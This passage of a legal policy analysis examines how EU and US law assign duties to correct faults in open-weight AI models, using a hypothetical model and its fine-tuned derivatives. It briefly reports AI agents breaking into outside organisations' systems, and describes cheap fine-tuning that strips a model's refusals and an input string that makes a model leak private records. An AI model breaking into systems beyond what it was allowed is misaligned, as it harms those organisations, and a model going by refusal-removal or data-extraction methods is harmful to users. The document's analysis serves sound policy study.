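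The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission, the EU's executive, applies these rules. They do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training a model with one billion weights typically takes about that many. A model that can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech, doesn't count, even if its training exceeded that threshold.

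If Alder's developer uploads the weights to Hugging Face, the developer is the provider and the platform is not. The Act defines distributors, companies that pass on other people's products, only for AI systems, not for models. An inference provider that later offers Alder is not the first to supply it, so it probably isn't the model's provider either. The rules for models therefore put no duty on the platform or the inference provider, the two parties that can most easily cut off supply after release.

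Developers outside the EU have the same duties unless they clearly rule out use of the model in the EU. If they do rule it out, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the model's provider, even though it may lack the data and code needed to repair the model.

### What the open-source exemption removes

The European Commission's *Article 53* lists four duties for providers of general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model up-to-date information about its abilities and limits, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training content. The duty to inform other companies is the closest the Act comes to a general duty to warn about a faulty model. If Alder's developer confirmed that an odd string made the model reveal private material, it would presumably have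 to mention this in the documentation to keep it accurate.

The open-source exemption removes the two documentation duties and, for developers outside the EU, the duty to appoint a representative there. An exempt developer must still meet the copyright duty, publish the summary and cooperate with the authorities, but the software firm would not learn about the string from any of this. The Commission justifies the exemption in its guidelines partly on the ground that published weights and instructions make a model transparent, but the firm cannot learn from the weights alone what the developer has since discovered about them.

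To qualify for the exemption, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, change and share the model without paying. A licence doesn't qualify if it bans commercial use or requires companies with many users to obtain a separate licence. It may restrict uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights, if the limits are proportionate and don't discriminate. Whether a licence could also require people to install safety corrections is unclear, because that would limit which version they run rather than what they use it for. A developer that added such a requirement might lose the exemption.

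Other remedies fit the exemption more easily. The developer may verify users before they download the model, and may collect personal data strictly for the model's security. Alder's developer could argue that a mailing list used only for security warnings meets that condition. The developer could also sell an optional update service, as long as people can use the model freely without it.

### Extra duties for models with systemic risk

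The exemption does not cover models with *systemic risk*. This is a risk that is specific to the most advanced models, could significantly affect the EU market, and could spread through products built on those models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate others. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that its model will reach it. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission does not accept safeguards as a reason. This makes particular sense for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards.

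Article 55 requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to test it, assess and reduce those risks, keep it secure, and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures. The Commission considers that these duties begin when the main training run starts and continue while the model is in use. It treats a corrected version from the same developer as part of the same model. If Alder had systemic risk, its developer could not end these duties by publishing Alder-1.1 and declaring the original obsolete.

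The Act does not specify how to reduce a risk in copies that the developer can't change. The guidelines call for effective, adequate and proportionate measures, which for an open-weight model might mean a corrected version, a patch for derivatives and warnings to the main inference providers. The duty to reduce risks also covers only systemic ones. A fault that leaks some retailers' order records is serious, but it may not be large enough to count as a systemic risk.

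The reporting duty covers serious incidents, meaning malfunctions that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a derivative model used by a retailer leaked order records, the leak might qualify, since EU law treats data protection as a fundamental right and "indirectly" seems broad enough to include harm through a derivative. But the original developer can report only the incidents it learns about, and these rules don't require the retailer to tell it.

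A voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed it and Meta had not. The Commission mainly checks whether signatories keep to the Code, and may take their commitments into account when setting fines. Developers that don't sign must explain how their own measures meet the Act's requirements, and can expect more requests for information.

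### When a modifier becomes a provider

The software firm made Alder-Support and published it under its own name, so it might seem to be the model's provider. The Act does not say who must comply after someone fine-tunes a general-purpose model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. The European Commission filled the gap in its guidelines. A modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator of such a change, the Commission uses the amount of computing:

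*computing used for the modification > ⅓ × computing used to train the original model*

Suppose training Alder took 3 × 10²⁴ operations. The threshold is then 10²⁴ operations, and a fine-tune of 10²⁰ operations would use only one ten-thousandth of that. A common estimate is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, so Alder could be a model with 50 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens. The software firm's fine-tune would then cover about 330 million tokens of customer-service transcripts. It would need more than three trillion tokens to reach the threshold.

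If a modifier can't reasonably find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the guidelines substitute a fixed line:

| What the modifier knows about the original model | Line for becoming a provider | How far a fine-tune of 10²⁰ falls short |
|---|---|---|
| It took 3 × 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁴ | 10,000 times |
| Computing unknown, no systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²² | About 330 times |
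| Computing unknown, systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ | About 33,000 times |

The threshold is therefore 30 times lower for a modifier that can't work out Alder's figure than for one that knows it. Alder's developer could prevent this by publishing the figure.

A modifier that crosses the threshold for becoming a provider has to document only its own changes and training data. If the original model had systemic risk, though, the modifier takes on all the duties for such models. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may cross the threshold at present and says it set the threshold mainly with the future in mind.

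The high threshold for treating a modifier as a provider spares small modifiers paperwork. Hugging Face had more than 190,000 declared fine-tuning links in 2025, and a rule that made all of those modifiers providers would have imposed heavy documentation requirements on hobbyists. The threshold is also relative to the size of the original training run, because the same change takes more computing on a larger model.

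However, the amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of the danger, because removing a safeguard takes little of it. Anthropic spent about $4,400 on computing to suppress GLM-5.3's refusals. If a rented processor costs $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, that money buys about 3 × 10²¹ operations. If training GLM-5.3 took more than 10²⁵ operations, the threshold of one-third of that amount is at least 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly a thousand times higher. Adding dangerous knowledge can also take little training. The hostile fine-tuning in *Deep Ignorance* used only about 0.05% as much text as the models' original training.

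Merging models takes very little computing, but the guidelines count the computing used to train all the merged models towards the new model's total. They don't specify whether it also counts as computing used for the modification. If it does, someone who spent a few minutes merging Alder with another model of the same size could become a provider, even though the person who removed Alder's refusals would not.

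The one-third test is only indicative, so the European Commission could argue that removing the refusals from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing that takes. A modifier would have a good reply, because the Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original computing.

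The guidelines hold anyone who makes large changes to a model responsible, partly because the original developer "cannot reasonably foresee" how such changes will affect systemic risk. By the same reasoning, the original developer should foresee cheap and common changes, such as the removal of refusals, and include them in its own risk assessment. This is a legal argument for worst-case tests like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss.

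### What the Commission can request

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a provider to comply with its documentation and copyright duties, to reduce a systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after evaluating the model and finding serious, well-supported grounds for concern. A restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be necessary and appropriate. Before making a request, the Commission can hold talks with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. A provider that refuses a request risks a fine.

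The Commission can send requests under Article 93 only to providers. It therefore cannot use the article against a modifier that stays below the threshold for becoming a provider, or against the platform that hosts the modifier's model.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models, and the Omnibus did not change that. Withdrawal means any measure that aims to stop a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Recall means any measure that aims to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it.

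Withdrawal suits an open-weight model fairly well. Alder's developer can delete its download page and ask platforms to remove mirrors. Recall is harder to apply, because the developer can't retrieve or disable other people's copies. The definition of recall also mentions only deployers, a term that excludes people who use AI privately.

Both definitions depend on the aim of a measure, not its success. If the Commission reads Article 93 the same way, Alder's developer could carry out a recall by contacting every known holder, publishing a notice and asking inference providers to switch the model off. Many copies might keep running, but the developer would have done what was possible, so a fine for failing to retrieve every copy would be hard to defend.

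### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The guidelines excuse them from retraining those models if retraining is impossible, information about the training data is missing, or retrieving that information would be a disproportionate burden.

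*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the European Commission's enforcement procedure. The Commission can demand access to a model's weights and to the infrastructure that runs it. It can download an open-weight model's weights without making a demand, but would still need the developer's help to inspect anything unpublished. A developer has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, and the Commission normally has five years to impose a fine. The Commission can also reopen a closed case if the developer breaks its commitments or the model's systemic risks change significantly. Those risks might change if someone finds a new way to misuse weights that have already been released.

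The European Commission's most useful power over open-weight models is probably the interim order. Before opening a case, the Commission can keep a model off the market if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer broke the Act. The order must come before release to have much effect. Z.AI's two-week delay before publishing GLM-5.3 would have left some time for one.

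So far the Commission has mainly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 providers received requests, some about safety and others about copyright, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). On 11 September a Commission spokesperson said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

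The best-known information requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents broke into outside organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to those incidents. None of these accounts describes a withdrawal or recall, so the Commission's view of what a recall of copied weights requires remains untested. The Commission's capacity is also limited, since the unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small, according to Christoph.

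### Correcting high-risk systems

The retailer's chat window is unlikely to be high-risk, but software that ranks job applicants is. If a recruitment company builds such software on Alder-Support and sells it to employers, the company is the provider of that system, whether or not it counts as a modifier of the model. Under Article 20, if the company has reason to think the system breaks the Act's requirements, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system and tell the employers who use it. If the system is dangerous, the company must also investigate the cause and inform the authorities. Employers who suspect a danger must stop using the system and report the danger.

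These duties will apply to recruitment software from 2 December 2027. They will apply to high-risk systems in products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, anyone who makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes over as its provider, as long as the system remains high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. The definition doesn't depend on how much compute the change uses. A company that removed a safeguard from the recruitment software using little compute could therefore take on the whole duty to correct it, although the same change to Alder alone would fall far below the compute threshold for modified models.

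The rule might also discourage repairs, because an employer might accidentally become the provider by attaching a safety patch that made the software less accurate. The recruitment company could reduce this risk by planning for patches in its initial assessment. Guidance may help, but in June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification and supply-chain responsibilities, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026).

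The Omnibus specifies that when a company takes over an AI system, the previous provider must tell that company about the system's known limitations and failure modes and give it access for testing. The previous provider can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Another rule requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with the supplier of any model inside it on the information and help the provider needs. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose model. Alder's developer might therefore need agreements with companies it has never heard of. Article 25 does not specify whether standard terms on a download page would be enough. The Omnibus added fines for breaking either rule.

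### Who must act on each kind of fault

Applied to the three kinds of fault, these rules give different answers depending on the size of the model and the product it is in:

| Fault | Open-source model without systemic risk | Model with systemic risk | Inside a high-risk system, once those rules apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited | Nobody has a duty to correct it | The developer must reduce any systemic risk and report serious incidents | The system's provider must correct it |
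| Introduced | Nobody has a duty to correct it | The developer must cover foreseeable systemic risks; a modifier above the line has the same duties for its own version | The system's provider must correct it |
| Removed safeguard | Usually nobody | The developer must consider foreseeable removal; a modifier below the line usually has no duty | Whoever removed it, if the change was a substantial modification |

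A developer's duties over an inherited fault can depend on how much computing was used to train the model, which has little to do with the fault. Alder was trained with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, which puts it below the systemic-risk threshold. If it also qualified for the open-source exemption, its developer could learn about the odd string, tell nobody and still comply with these rules, although it might face claims for compensation under other laws. If training had taken four times as much computing, the developer would have had to report a serious incident caused by the string.

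The software firm is the natural party to repair the weakened refusals in Alder-Support, but the Act's rules for models don't require it to. Even if the firm used enough computing power to become a provider, its duties would mostly be paperwork, because the duty to reduce risks applies only to models with systemic risk.

Sexual images are an exception to the gap for removed safeguards. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems intended to make intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system that can foreseeably make such images without significant technical modification, if it lacks adequate measures to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. An app that undresses people in photographs would clearly fall under the ban, even if its maker built it on someone else's open weights.

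The ban is harder to apply to an adapter file on a hosting platform, because it covers AI systems and an adapter does nothing until someone combines it with an image generator and the software to run it. A company that offers the generator could argue that training an adapter is a significant technical modification, but a critic could reply that people can do it at home in minutes.

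## Liability for harm and duties to update software

The AI Act leaves many faults that nobody has a duty to correct. People harmed by a faulty product may still be able to sue, and the prospect of paying compensation gives companies a reason to repair the product before any regulator orders them to.

A company that considers only money will make a repair if:

*cost of repair < expected compensation × share of use that the repair reaches*

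Suppose Alder's developer expects a fault to lead to €100,000 in claims, spread evenly across the model's use, and a correction costs €40,000. If the correction reaches 62% of use, as in the earlier example of a model that runs mostly on central servers, it prevents €62,000 in claims and is worth making. If it reaches 24%, as in the laptop example, it prevents €24,000 in claims, which is less than it costs. Liability therefore works best when it falls on whoever can change the copies that do the harm.

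dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, an essay by the founder of the open-source web software Drupal, supports the same principle. Drupal's developers are not responsible for a fraudulent website that somebody builds with their code. But they do control how they handle security flaws, so they prepare fixes in private, publish them with a warning and tell site owners to upgrade.

### What EU product liability covers

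*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It applies to products first placed on the EU market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or a remote server. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

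The Directive takes effect through national laws, which some countries are late in passing. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

The starting date of the new liability rules could exclude many models that are still in use. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains that, under the European Commission's guidance on product cybersecurity, a version of a program enters the market once, when its maker first offers it, and not again with each download. If courts apply the same rule to liability, a copy of GLM-5.3 downloaded in 2028 will still fall under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software. A derivative published in 2027 could fall under the new rules, so its modifier might face stricter liability than the original developer.

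Only individuals can claim under the Directive, which covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss or corruption of private data. It does not cover privacy breaches, discrimination or purely financial loss. Someone who breathed poisonous gas after following Alder-Support's advice could have a claim, but customers whose order records leaked through Alder's odd string would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law.

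The defendant might reply that bad advice is information, which the Directive does not treat as a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice rejected a claim by a reader who had a toxic reaction after following a newspaper column's advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot's answer resembles that column, but running software generates it, and the new Directive holds manufacturers responsible when they design products that can develop unexpected harmful behaviour. The injured person probably has the better argument, but courts have not settled the question.

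Claimants normally have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. A court can order the defendant to disclose evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect or the link once the claimant shows it is likely. The person who breathed the gas would not need to explain how fine-tuning changed Alder-Support's weights.

The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive to help people whose claims depend on proving fault, but it withdrew the proposal. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gaps this left. Lawmakers were still divided in late October over whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

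### Missing updates and the manufacturer's control

The Product Liability Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that fails to provide them can lose a defence. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on the market. They can't use this defence if the defect is a lack of updates needed for safety and the product was still within their control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates, directly or through somebody else.

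This rule matters most for dangers that appear after release, such as a new method of attack. Alder's odd string worked from the beginning, so its developer couldn't use that defence. The developer would instead have to prove that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the fault. The Directive allows a court to judge this over the whole period the developer had control. If researchers learned how to find such strings a year after release, while the developer could still issue updates, this defence might fail.

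It is unclear whether the developer of an open-weight model has control in this sense. Alder's developer can publish new weights at any time, which looks like an ability to supply updates, but it can't install them on other people's machines. The Directive excuses a manufacturer from liability for missing updates where supplying or installing them is beyond its control, for example because an owner ignored one. Publishing a correction should therefore answer a claim that the developer failed to provide one, but it would not answer a claim that the original Alder was defective when released.

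A better version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so developers need not worry that a correction will count as an admission of a defect. The control test might be less helpful, because a developer that deletes its page and stops maintaining a model could argue that it has given up control and is no longer liable for missing updates. That argument would be weak if the developer still had the training data and a Hugging Face account, since it could then supply an update.

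### When the modifier counts as the manufacturer

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability. If product safety rules define a substantial modification, that definition applies. Otherwise, a modification is substantial only if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates or increases a hazard.

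This test reflects the danger of a change better than the AI Act's computing threshold does. A fine-tune that uses little compute but removes a model's refusals could meet it. But such changes might not count as substantial if the developer foresaw them in its risk assessment.

The software firm may be a manufacturer even without this rule, because the Directive's definition also covers anyone who develops a product or sells it under their own name. Being a manufacturer in this sense affects the firm's liability for inherited faults. Someone liable only as a modifier can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part of the product that the modification didn't affect, but a company that builds a product from other people's components is also liable for defects in those components.

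*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) places this liability on deployers of modified models. That is slightly too broad, because a deployer is liable only if it also fits the definition of a manufacturer or another supplier. The furniture retailer probably does, because it presents the chat window as its own. Gomes also notes that liability gives commercial companies an incentive but does little about non-commercial misuse.

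Under the Directive, a manufacturer has control over a modification that it "authorises or consents to". An open licence gives everybody permission to modify the model, so a literal reading could make Alder's developer liable for dangerous changes it has never heard of. The Directive says that a manufacturer does not consent to the connection of another product just by making it technically possible or failing to forbid it. An open licence goes further because it gives permission, but a court would probably look for approval of a particular change. Otherwise, the rule on outside modifiers would hardly ever apply to open models.

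### Whether free weights are a commercial product

The Directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Such software, as the Directive describes it, has openly shared source code that anyone may use, change and pass on. Many open-weight models may not fit this description, because their developers keep the training code private or restrict how people use the weights. This may matter little to a university that publishes a model for research, since the Directive covers only commercial supply anyway.

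A company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. The Directive's example is products handed out in a sponsorship campaign. Supplying software is also commercial if the company receives users' personal data in exchange and uses it for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. Uploading a model to an open repository is not commercial in itself.

Alder's developer gives away the weights and sells access to the same model on its own servers. Two rules in the Commission's cybersecurity guidance support different conclusions about whether the free release is commercial. According to Orrick, free software can count as commercial if its supplier uses it to make money from other products or services, but a free "community version" of a paid program, with almost the same code, does not. The guidance doesn't govern liability, so courts could take either view.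 If the developer releases the weights mainly to attract customers to its paid service, a court could reasonably find that the supply is commercial.

If a free model is not supplied commercially, a company that builds it into a commercial product is liable for its defects, and the injured person can't claim under the Directive from the model's developers. The software firm could then have to pay for a fault in Alder that it couldn't have repaired. That would give it a good reason to choose a base model whose developer regularly publishes corrections.

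Hugging Face is unlikely to be liable merely for hosting Alder-Support. An online marketplace can be liable if it leads an ordinary customer to think that it is the seller or controls the seller, and it fails to name a responsible company within a month. Hugging Face shows who uploaded each model, and most of its downloads involve no sale.

### Security updates under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) goes further than the Product Liability Directive by making some updates compulsory. It covers commercially supplied hardware and software that connect to a device or network. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must handle security vulnerabilities throughout a support period, which normally lasts at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have also had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, with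 an early warning within 24 hours. The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the reporting duty includes products already on the market.

Manufacturers are responsible for the whole product, including components from others. A company that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component should tell the maintainer, fix the problem and, where applicable, share the fix. This would help if someone first noticed a flaw in Alder in a product built on Alder-Support, because the information would be passed back up the supply chain.

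The Act has lighter rules for open-source software stewards. These are organisations, such as foundations, that support free software over a long period and help keep it viable for commercial use. The European Union's *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards* (2024) requires a steward to have a documented security policy that encourages developers to handle vulnerabilities well, but authorities cannot fine a steward for breaking the Act. A company that offers free and paid versions of the same open-source program has a steward's duties for the free one, according to Orrick. An individual who publishes a free version has no duties under the Act.

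Bare weights probably fall outside the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. The Act defines software as computer code, which generally means machine code or source code, according to a March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)*. Weights are numbers that a program reads, not instructions that a computer follows. A download is more likely to be covered if it includes the program or a chat template with instructions in it. An installed app is covered as a whole, so its maker can't ignore a weakness because it comes from the model inside. A chat window on a website usually isn't covered, because the Act doesn't generally apply to software that runs only on a remote server.

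Even when a product is covered, the duty to fix it concerns weaknesses that a cyber threat can exploit. The odd string fits that description, since an attacker could use it to get other people's order records. Dangerous advice about cleaning products is a poor fit, because the customer only asked a question. The uncensored Alder-Support may help fraudsters attack other people, but that is not a security hole in the fraudsters' own software.

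Under the Act, a security update that only reduces risk, without changing the product's purpose, does not count as a substantial modification. An app maker could therefore block a string without treating the result as a new product.

### Warning and recall in US common law

In the US, most product liability law comes from state courts. The American Law Institute summarised the main rules in its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which many courts consult but not all follow. Courts have not settled whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead, including a claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

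Under the *Restatement*, a seller can be liable for failing to warn people about a danger after the sale if a reasonable seller would have warned them. That depends on whether the seller knows or should know of a substantial risk, whether it can identify people who are probably unaware of the risk, whether it can reach them with a warning they can act on, and whether the risk is serious enough to justify the effort.

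Alder's developer might meet the first condition as soon as it confirms a serious fault, but it would usually fail the second because it has no list of who holds copies. A developer that registered its users would have a stronger duty to contact them, so some developers might avoid keeping a list. The software firm's duty is clearer if the retailer is a paying customer, because the firm then knows whom to warn.

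The duty to recall is much narrower. A seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if the government has specifically ordered a recall, or if the seller starts one voluntarily and carries it out carelessly. Courts have been reluctant to go further because recalls are expensive and public agencies are better placed to weigh the costs. The rule has an awkward result for open weights. If Alder's developer announced a recall and then forgot to tell half the providers on its list, it could be liable for a careless recall. It would avoid that liability by never starting one, though it might still be liable for failing to warn.

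Original developers also benefit from the rule for component makers. Under the *Restatement*, the maker of a component is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into the final product and this made the product defective. Alder's developer might be taking part in the design of Alder-Support if it sent engineers to help the software firm choose its training data, but not if it only published Alder for anyone to download.

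### US legislation on derivatives and open weights

SB 1047, a California bill, would have required some AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and similarly severe harm, including harm from modified versions of their models. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model would have taken over this responsibility only if they used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. The bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies they controlled. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that rules aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security.

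SB 53, which took effect in California in January 2026, is mainly about transparency. It has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards the total. Developers must publish a report when they release a new or substantially modified model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an authority within 24 hours. The law does not require them to correct or withdraw released weights.

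The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would establish in federal law that AI systems are products. Injured people could sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn. A deployer that substantially modified a system would be liable as if it were the developer, much as under the EU's rule. Developers could not use contracts with deployers to waive their liability. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

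In 2026 the federal debate has focused on whether to restrict open-weight models, not on who should repair them. In July, dri.es cited an Axios report that US officials had considered measures that could stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations had signed an industry letter defending open weights. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied wanting a ban and supported compulsory safety tests for any sufficiently capable model, whether open or closed. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the government was still considering a ban in early August.

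The essay proposes that a government should block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. The case for a ban would be weaker if people could get the same weights from another country. A ban on use would affect American deployers and inference providers, but not copies abroad. It could also hinder repairs. If companies could keep a Chinese model they already had but not download new versions, they would lose access to the developer's corrections.

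### One injury under both systems

Suppose Alder's developer publishes the weights free of charge in January 2028. In March, the software firm releases Alder-Support and supplies it to the furniture retailer. The fine-tuning has made the model more likely to give unsafe advice about dangerous chemicals. On 1 June the developer publishes a corrected Alder that does not develop this problem after ordinary fine-tuning, and posts a notice explaining why people should switch. The firm does nothing. On 1 September a customer follows advice from the retailer's chat window to clean a sofa with bleach and ammonia, and the fumes injure the customer's lungs.

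Under EU law, the customer could claim from both the retailer and the firm. The retailer is probably the manufacturer of the chat window, and the firm made the defective component inside it. Each is liable for the full amount, and whichever pays can try to recover a share from the other. If the firm is small, the retailer may have agreed by contract to waive that right. Neither company can use a disclaimer to avoid liability to the customer.

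The firm's model was already defective in March, so the firm would be liable even if nobody had ever corrected Alder. The three-month delay mainly makes it harder for the firm to argue that nobody could have discovered the problem.

The claim against Alder's developer is weaker. If the developer supplied the weights outside a commercial activity, the Directive does not apply to it. Otherwise, the customer could argue that Alder was defective because its caution disappeared under the kind of fine-tuning that any developer should expect. The corrected version helps show that a sturdier design was possible, but does not by itself prove that the first was defective. The developer would answer that the firm's fine-tuning caused the danger.

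In the US, the customer would probably sue the retailer and the firm for negligence and might add a product liability claim. The delay matters more here, because the court would ask what a reasonable company would have done after 1 June. American courts generally don't let claimants use a repair made after the injury as proof of fault, but the June correction came before the injury, so the customer could rely on it. The firm may also have failed in its duty to warn the retailer. The component rule would protect Alder's developer unless the original Alder was defective, and the developer's June notice would help it defend against a claim that it failed to warn.

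| Party | EU Product Liability Directive | US common law | Effect of the three-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | Probably liable as manufacturer of the chat window | Liable if it was careless | Stronger evidence of carelessness if it knew or should have known about the correction |
| Software firm | Probably liable for the defective component | Liable if it was careless; perhaps also for a defective product or failure to warn | Hard to excuse, especially in the US |
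| Alder's developer | Not liable if the supply was non-commercial; otherwise open to argument | Probably protected by the component rule | Helps the developer, because it had offered a repair and a warning |

The Cyber Resilience Act's main duties would apply by then, but the Act would probably add nothing, because the chat window runs on a website and bad cleaning advice is not a security vulnerability.

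Neither system of liability sets a deadline for installing a correction. A US court would have to decide how long a reasonable firm needs, and it might allow more time for a full repair than for a temporary one. Three months could be a fair time to retrain and test Alder-Support, but it is much harder to justify for a filter that stops the chat window from recommending bleach and ammonia.

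## Proposals for dividing the duties

The laws described so far can easily leave nobody obliged to repair a faulty model. Since 2024 several organisations and researchers have proposed ways to divide the work. Some give each party a list of tasks. Others assign most of the responsibility to the original developer, the companies that distribute models, or whoever made the choice that led to the harm. Nearly all are mainly about preventing faults and contain much less about repairing a model that people already have.

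### Lists of duties for each role

Several later proposals cite the list that Partnership on AI drew up after its 2024 workshop. The list has 15 measures, each with the parties mainly responsible for it. Ten are for preventing harm, two for detecting it and three for responding to it. The original developer is mainly responsible for 12, including filtering training data, testing the model and watching for misuse. Companies that build products are mainly responsible for six, and hosting platforms for five. Those who modify the model are mainly responsible only for adding safety measures suited to their own use of it, but have a supporting role in seven other measures.

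The workshop illustrated how the duties fit together with the example of sexual images made without consent. The developer screens its training data, and the developer and modifiers add filters. The platform acts against models tailored to make such images, and the app maker detects the images and lets users report them. Social media companies then limit their spread. If one party fails, another may still prevent the harm. But each can also assume that somebody else will deal with the problem, and Partnership on AI acknowledges that responsibilities can go unmet.

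The list barely covers faults that people discover after release. Developers and platforms should have policies for ending support and hosting, but nobody has to publish or install a corrected version. If Alder's developer confirmed that the odd string worked, it could follow the list just by deleting the download page. The software firm that weakened Alder-Support's refusals would have only a supporting role in the response. Partnership on AI expected modifiers to need closer attention as their part of the industry matured, and with so many derivatives in use, they probably need it now.

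The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues also assigns duties by role, but the duties depend on risk. A model is in the green zone if the remaining risk would be acceptable even if someone stripped its safeguards, and the developer of such a model can publish the weights with ordinary precautions. In the yellow zone, the developer and hosting platforms must both reduce the risk, and the developer restricts or stages the release. In the red zone, the developer suspends the release.

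A model can move into the red zone without anyone changing its weights. The framework compares society's capacity to withstand harm with the danger from a model's abilities, its likely misusers and the conditions of its use. Any of these can change after release, for example if somebody finds a way to get more capability from existing weights. If a released model enters the red zone, Tse and colleagues write, mitigation must shift to "ecosystem-level responses". The post-release measures they suggest include tracing derivatives, sharing warnings, and having platforms and deployers check users' identities and monitor use. They don't specify who would declare an emergency, coordinate the response or pay for it.

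The framework also calls for modifiers, platforms and deployers to set up internal procedures, because the developer's procedures don't cover them. It deliberately leaves open who is responsible when somebody modifies a released model for harmful purposes. This is candid, but it leaves no guidance for the uncensored Alder-Support, the case where guidance would be most useful. Z.AI, which helped write the framework, has an interest in the answer because other people have stripped the safeguards from its GLM-5.3. The framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice.

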